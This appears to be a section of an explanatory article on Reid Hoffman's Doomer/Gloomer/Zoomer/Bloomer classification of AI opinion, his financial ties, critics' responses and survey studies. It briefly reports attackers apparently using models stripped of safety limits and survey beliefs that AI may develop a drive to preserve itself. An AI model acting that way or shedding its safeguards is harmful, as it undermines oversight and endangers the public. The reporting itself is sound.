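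Hoffman gave the *Washington Post* an interview the same week, which the Russian news agency Prime summarised in *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026). He said that the views of both sides worried him and that he hoped to help find a pragmatic middle way. He suggested free AI assistants to help Americans with health, education and legal questions. He also said towns should get legally binding benefits from data centres, such as lower electricity bills, guaranteed jobs and protection from noise and pollution. He was more guarded about slowing down than he had been in the essay. He accepted that people could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but added that it could also strengthen cyber defences and speed up vaccine development.

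### Slowing down and prediction

Hoffman spoke at a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026, a week after Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run. He said people often hope that slowing down will let them perfectly predict the future, but "it's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, took this to mean that Hoffman still doesn't want anyone to slow down.

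Taken literally, Hoffman's remark is compatible with the September essay, since someone can support slower development without believing that it makes the future predictable. But the remark doesn't weaken Amodei's case for pacing, which is that safety work needs time to catch up. That case never depended on perfect prediction, because an evaluator can find a dangerous fault in a model without knowing what 2029 will look like.

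It also fits badly with iterative deployment. If new models come out faster than anyone can study them, a slower pace would improve prediction in the modest sense that Bloomers need. So the essay and the remark don't contradict each other, but a listener in December would have struggled to guess that Hoffman had applauded a slowdown in September.

In July Hoffman published an essay arguing that AI helps cyberattackers before it helps defenders, and that the dangerous years in between have already begun. In December he forecast a "cyber hurricane" for 2027. He pointed to an October attack that overheated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought the attackers had probably used downloadable models stripped of their safety limits. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

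A Doomer might want to stop developing AI that is good at hacking. Hoffman rejects that and wants to put computing power and effort into defence, a position a Zoomer could accept. But if attackers benefit first, an obvious remedy is to delay wide release so that defenders get each new model well before the public does.

### Hoffman's financial interests

Hoffman has a stake in much of the industry he writes about. He sits on Microsoft's board. In the introduction to *Superagency*, he says he donated to OpenAI in 2015, led the first investment in its for-profit arm in 2019 and was on its board until early 2023. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi. He has co-founded Manas AI, a drug discovery company, and invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. His firm, Greylock, has also invested in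 Anthropic.

Hoffman's interests overlap with several of the disputes. When he called the pause foolish, Inflection was training its own large models and had raised $1.3 billion three months earlier. When he named four responsible companies in October 2025, he had ties to three of them. In September 2026 he applauded two chief executives for supporting pacing, and he has invested in the companies they run.

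Hoffman's OpenAI shares are a partial exception. A spokesperson told Goldman that he holds them through his non-profit foundation and that any gains will pay for his philanthropy. That weakens the idea that he promotes OpenAI to enrich himself, though he still has reason to want the shares to rise.

Hoffman writes in the book that some people might say his optimism is hype, his idealism is a way to make money, and his many roles give him a continuing incentive to exaggerate AI's benefits and play down its dangers. He replies that the opposite is true, and that he is involved because he believes AI can do great good. He says that seeing its progress at first hand has strengthened this belief, and that he stays alert to dangers because he wants the technology to succeed.

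This is a decent answer to the accusation of insincerity. People do invest in things they already believe in, and a long-term investor has good reason to fear a disaster that would turn the public against AI. But a sincere person can still be biased. Hoffman and Beato acknowledge this in the same introduction, writing that groups are generally good at "rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good".

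The reply also assumes that what is good for AI's long-term success is good for everyone. An investor shares in the profits if a risky release goes well, while much of the harm from a bad one falls on other people. This gives him a reason to accept more risk than they would, even if he wants the technology to benefit them.

However, not all of his investments give him a reason to side with the Zoomers. Sacks alleged that Anthropic would gain from regulation, and if he was right, its investors could profit from strict rules. Agreed limits on the pace of development might also protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Hoffman's interests therefore can't show whether he is wrong to support pacing, or whether he was wrong to oppose the 2023 pause, but they are a reason to want a clearer commitment than he has given. He writes that he is "ready to adapt, if necessary", but doesn't say what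 evidence would persuade him that adapting was necessary.

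## How have safety researchers and other critics received the four camps?

Most of the people whom Hoffman and Beato would call Doomers or Gloomers seem to have ignored the four camps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long surveys of AI news from a safety point of view, does not appear to have reviewed *Superagency*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, and Doom Debates, a podcast about the risk of extinction from AI, do not appear to have reviewed it either. Much of the case against the four-camp classification therefore comes from arguments about the word "doomer" and from research that doesn't mention the book.

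The closest thing to a reply from a safety campaigner came from Aza Raskin, in a friendly conversation on Hoffman's own podcast. Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that warns about the social effects of technology, which republished the episode as a *FEED DROP*. He didn't discuss the labels, but he attacked the confidence that Bloomers draw from history. He said the most outdated belief in AI is that people will muddle through because they always have. He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of the industrial revolution, citing child labour and lead pollution, and thought the same performance with AI would earn an F. Hoffman agreed that people need a much better grade this time, and said AI could help them get it.

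Raskin accepts that people survived earlier technologies and gained from them, but he doubts that surviving a C-minus performance once is evidence that they could survive another. Hoffman's answer works only if AI improves people's judgement before it does them serious damage.

General reviewers had more to say about the reasoning in *Superagency* than about its labels. An anonymous reviewer for Kirkus Reviews accuses Hoffman and Beato of hyperbole, hasty generalisations and false dichotomies, and calls the book "largely sophomoric". The reviewer objects in particular to their comparison between regulating language models and outlawing robbery. Hoffman and Beato point out that laws against robbery don't guarantee that nobody gets mugged, and the reviewer replies that the two fields carry very different risks. The comparison may be meant only to show that no law removes all risk, which is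 true but doesn't help anyone decide how much risk from AI to accept. The reviewer gives no example of a false dichotomy, so that accusation is hard to assess.

*Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, published in People Matters, a publication for human resources managers, describes the book as almost a love letter to AI disruption and criticises it for leaving the hardest questions unanswered. A Goodreads reader is closer to the Gloomers' position, objecting that Hoffman trusts competition and repeated product releases to take the place of safety rules. The reader attributes this trust to his seat on Microsoft's board. The Washington Examiner's *Beware the tech overlord’s promise of ‘enlightenment’ through AI* (2025) attacks a newspaper article by Hoffman, mainly over how much personal data he expects people to give to AI.

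No prominent researcher on algorithmic bias or AI's effects on workers seems to have reviewed the book. This is a pity, because Hoffman describes Gloomers less consistently than he does the other camps, and a Gloomer reviewer could have said which description was accurate.

### "Doomer" as an insult

Hoffman calls himself a "bloomer", a word that suggests flowers and good health, whereas people often use "doomer" as an insult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of the name-calling that has made online debate about extinction tribal.

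*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, objects that the label turns a belief into part of a person's identity. Somebody called a doomer may expect AI to end badly because of the arguments and evidence they have seen so far. The post quotes the investor Paul Graham, who advises people to let as few things as possible into their identity because they can't think clearly about anything that is already part of it. The same problem affects Bloomers. Hoffman has told interviewers, business students and readers that he is one, so evidence against his optimism now also threatens his identity.

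Hoffman defends the word "doomer" by saying that doomers use it themselves. Some do, and those who dislike it have not agreed on a replacement. "AI safety" is too broad, since it also describes the work of people at OpenAI and Anthropic who are helping to build the systems. A defender could add that any public argument needs short names, and that *Superagency* makes its preferred camp easy to see.

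This is a fair defence of having labels but a weaker defence of this one, because a writer can describe somebody's view in a few more words without insulting them. Hoffman did so in September 2026, when he wrote that many experts were wrestling with existential risk "in good faith" and listed the remedies they were debating, including independent evaluations and international cooperation.

### Mixing predictions with policies

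A second problem is that the camps are defined by different kinds of things. In its summary, Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* defines Doomers by a prediction and a policy, Gloomers by a prediction alone, and Zoomers by a mood and a policy. Anyone who accepts a camp's prediction but rejects its policy is hard to place. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, warns of catastrophe but opposes stopping AI development.

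"Doomer" also lumps together people with very different predictions. One person might put the chance of extinction at 5% and think that high enough to justify expensive precautions, while another thinks extinction is nearly certain. They could support the same treaty for different reasons, or disagree about whether a treaty would be enough.

Research on what people disagree about suggests that these details matter. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. The models sorted the premises behind 1,943 conclusions into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and checked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of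 the pairs about existential risk, 37% of those about employment and 26% of those about human relationships.

The two sides of the extinction debate mostly agreed about current facts and what is worth protecting, but disagreed about forecasts and causes. Koçak and colleagues compare the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks that gradual, iterative development and countermeasures can keep the dangers manageable. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system and that there would be no second chance. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

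The case for iterative deployment depends on the same two questions. Asking people about them would reveal more about the argument between Bloomers and Doomers than asking which camp they belong to. The study has limits, since podcast guests are an odd sample of experts and the models had to fill in unstated premises for about three quarters of the conclusions. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

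A defender of the four camps could reply that political labels usually mix predictions with policies. "Environmentalist" is still a useful label because people who expect serious environmental damage tend to want action against it. Similarly, Field found that AI experts who thought people overstated the catastrophic risks also tended to want advanced AI sooner. The camps may therefore describe groups reasonably well while misdescribing individuals, including some who run important companies, like Amodei.

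### Expecting great benefits and wanting a pause

The scheme has no obvious place for somebody who, like a Bloomer, expects AI to do enormous good but, like a Doomer, wants to pause its development.

When Aria Finger, Hoffman's co-host, concluded that Raskin favoured a pause, Raskin called this a "dimensionality reduction", meaning that it treated several questions as one. He said companies had to coordinate and develop AI differently "because we still want the benefits". He saw almost nothing but advantages in medical AI. He wanted rules that included liability for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and strict limits on companion chatbots that try to maximise the time children spend with them.

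Hoffman told Raskin that letters calling for a pause were "frankly dumb", and repeated his 2023 objection that less careful developers would ignore them. He put the chance of the disaster Raskin feared above zero, but could not accept 60%, a figure he associated with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Although they disagreed about a pause, Hoffman said they agreed "1000%" when Raskin asked for laws to make companies disclose what they know about harm to users. Hoffman wanted companies to have to answer a fixed set of questions, and auditors to check the answers.

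Raskin's colleague Tristan Harris rejects the doomer label. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), he calls his position the opposite of a doomer's, because seeing the dangers clearly leads him to ask what people should steer towards instead. Hoffman and Beato give much the same advice about steering in their introduction. Harris, however, wants countries to set red lines so that humanity doesn't lose control of AI. At the time, he was about to appear in a documentary whose title includes "apocaloptimist", a word for people with this mixture of fear and hope.

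Hoffman could answer that Raskin and Harris are Bloomers who are mistaken about tactics. His Bloomers do accept some regulation, and he applauded a slowdown in September 2026. But Bloomers want companies to release AI widely, and Raskin complains that companies are already deploying it faster than any technology in history. Calling both Hoffman and Raskin Bloomers would obscure their main disagreement.

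### Do studies find four camps?

No study seems to have tested Hoffman and Beato's four groups directly. Three studies have used very different methods to examine how opinions on AI relate to one another.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk, and Field looked at which answers tended to occur together.

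Two clusters of belief emerged. The first is that AI is a controllable tool. On this view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Doomers fit the second cluster well, while Zoomers and Bloomers both seem to belong in the first. Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence. The possible answers included "as fast as possible" and "soon, but not as fast as possible", which are roughly what a Zoomer and a Bloomer would say. Membership of the controllable-tool cluster was associated with preferring either answer. This gives some support to the suspicion that the two camps share an outlook, although the survey didn't ask how companies should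 release their systems. The survey could not have identified Gloomers, because none of its nine statements concerned bias, disinformation or lost jobs.

The clusters are also made up of beliefs, so a single expert can hold some from each. In the survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it, but experts who hold both views are hard to assign to a camp. The survey's response rate was 10%, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

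*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts whose positions look very much like those of a Doomer, a Zoomer and a Gloomer. The first is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that a superintelligent system would probably wipe out humanity and calls for an international halt or strict controls. The second is a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes more technology can solve every material problem. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse harmful systems.

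The resemblance shows that three of the camps have real spokespeople, but not how many camps exist, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the three groups beforehand and read one text for each. They say they are not offering a complete taxonomy. None of the three texts represents a Bloomer.

In their account of DAIR, Oldenburg and Papyshev write that scholars who criticise AI's present harms favour regulation, but that some think the harms are too deep-rooted for governance to work. Hoffman's description of Gloomers combines the same two positions. DAIR, however, writes that people can reshape AI or reject it, so its own text shows little of the Gloomers' fatalism.

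The largest of the three studies, *Conditional Values* (2026), covered the general public. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 country samples whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted the respondents into eleven profiles by general values and social position, leaving out their opinions about AI, and then checked whether those opinions differed between profiles.

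The share of people who thought well of AI differed only modestly between profiles, from 49.1% in the least favourable to 62.2% in the most favourable. Opinions varied mostly among people with the same profile, so none of the eleven profiles amounted to a camp for or against AI. The best predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general. Flanders and Nungsari note that an earlier study did find enthusiasts, sceptics and undecided people, but it grouped people by their opinions about AI, which made such a separation likely.

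This is good evidence that the public doesn't divide into AI camps along the lines of its wider values, but poor evidence against Hoffman and Beato's scheme in particular, because asking whether AI is good or bad doesn't distinguish Bloomers from Zoomers, or Doomers from Gloomers. The book also describes the groups that dominate the public argument, and Flanders and Nungsari cite long-standing research showing that ordinary people's political opinions are less consistent with one another than those of elites. The finding is a bigger problem for McKinsey, which applied the four labels to employees.

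### Other ways to divide the debate

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, published a different classification in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and clinical trials.

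People who see AI's power but overlook the bottlenecks expect superintelligence to transform society more or less by itself. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in this quadrant, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite quadrant treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The three researchers put themselves in the "missing" quadrant, where people expect great changes but think institutions will determine how fast those changes happen and need reform.

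Hoffman's scheme puts Doomers and Zoomers at opposite ends, but this map places many of them close together. That is an advantage, because it shows their shared assumption that AI's abilities will determine nearly everything. Gloomers who want to limit the use of AI at work fit the opposite quadrant fairly well.

Hoffman belongs at least partly in the missing quadrant. He told Raskin that liability law stood in the way of the medical assistant he wants on every phone, and he compared an Illinois law against AI therapists to a rule allowing only horses and buggies. Kapoor and colleagues also complain about bans on legal advice from AI. They differ from him mainly on safety. They think the most neglected defence is society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover, while Hoffman and Beato put more weight on what companies learn from their users.

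The map also has a weakness, because it can put someone racing to build superintelligence in the same quadrant as someone trying to ban it, and a legislator would want to tell them apart. Like *Superagency*, it places the people who made it in the most favourable category. Oldenburg and Papyshev do something similar when they reject all three of their groups in favour of pragmatism. Hoffman's choice of the flattering label "Bloomer" is therefore a fairly common fault among people who classify debates.

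*AI Doomer Doublethink*, a newsletter post by a critic worried about present harms, also divides the debate into four camps: Accelerationists, Doomers, Cheerleaders and "Skeptics like me". The Skeptics' complaints include disinformation, lost jobs, faulty facial recognition, sexual images made without consent and court filings that cite invented cases. Hoffman and Beato would presumably call this writer a Gloomer, which suggests a bad mood rather than the careful judgement implied by "Skeptic".

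### Who else says "bloomer"?

Outside coverage of Hoffman and his book, few people seem to use "bloomer" for a camp in the AI debate. *Zoomer?*, an undated newsletter post, does use it, sorting people into Zoomers, Doomers and Bloomers but leaving out the Gloomers. It calls Sam Altman of OpenAI a perfect example of a Zoomer. Hoffman would probably disagree, since he counts OpenAI among the responsible labs.

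On the website Doom or Bloom, visitors can map their views on AI and compare them with those of public figures on a line from "Doom" to "Bloom". Its front page doesn't credit Hoffman, and its makers could easily have thought of the rhyme themselves. The list of figures starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting superintelligence research, and appears to be ordered from doom to bloom. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, comes between Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who warn of extinction. Because the site uses a single line, it places Gebru, a Gloomer who has criticised such warnings, among the Doomers.

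Other writers use different words for the optimists. The news agency AFP's guide to the debate, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026), uses "boosters" in its headline and adds "a cautious middle". A September 2026 version of a paper by Koçak and colleagues calls techno-optimists "boomers", a name Hoffman had rejected at the Council on Foreign Relations twenty months earlier.
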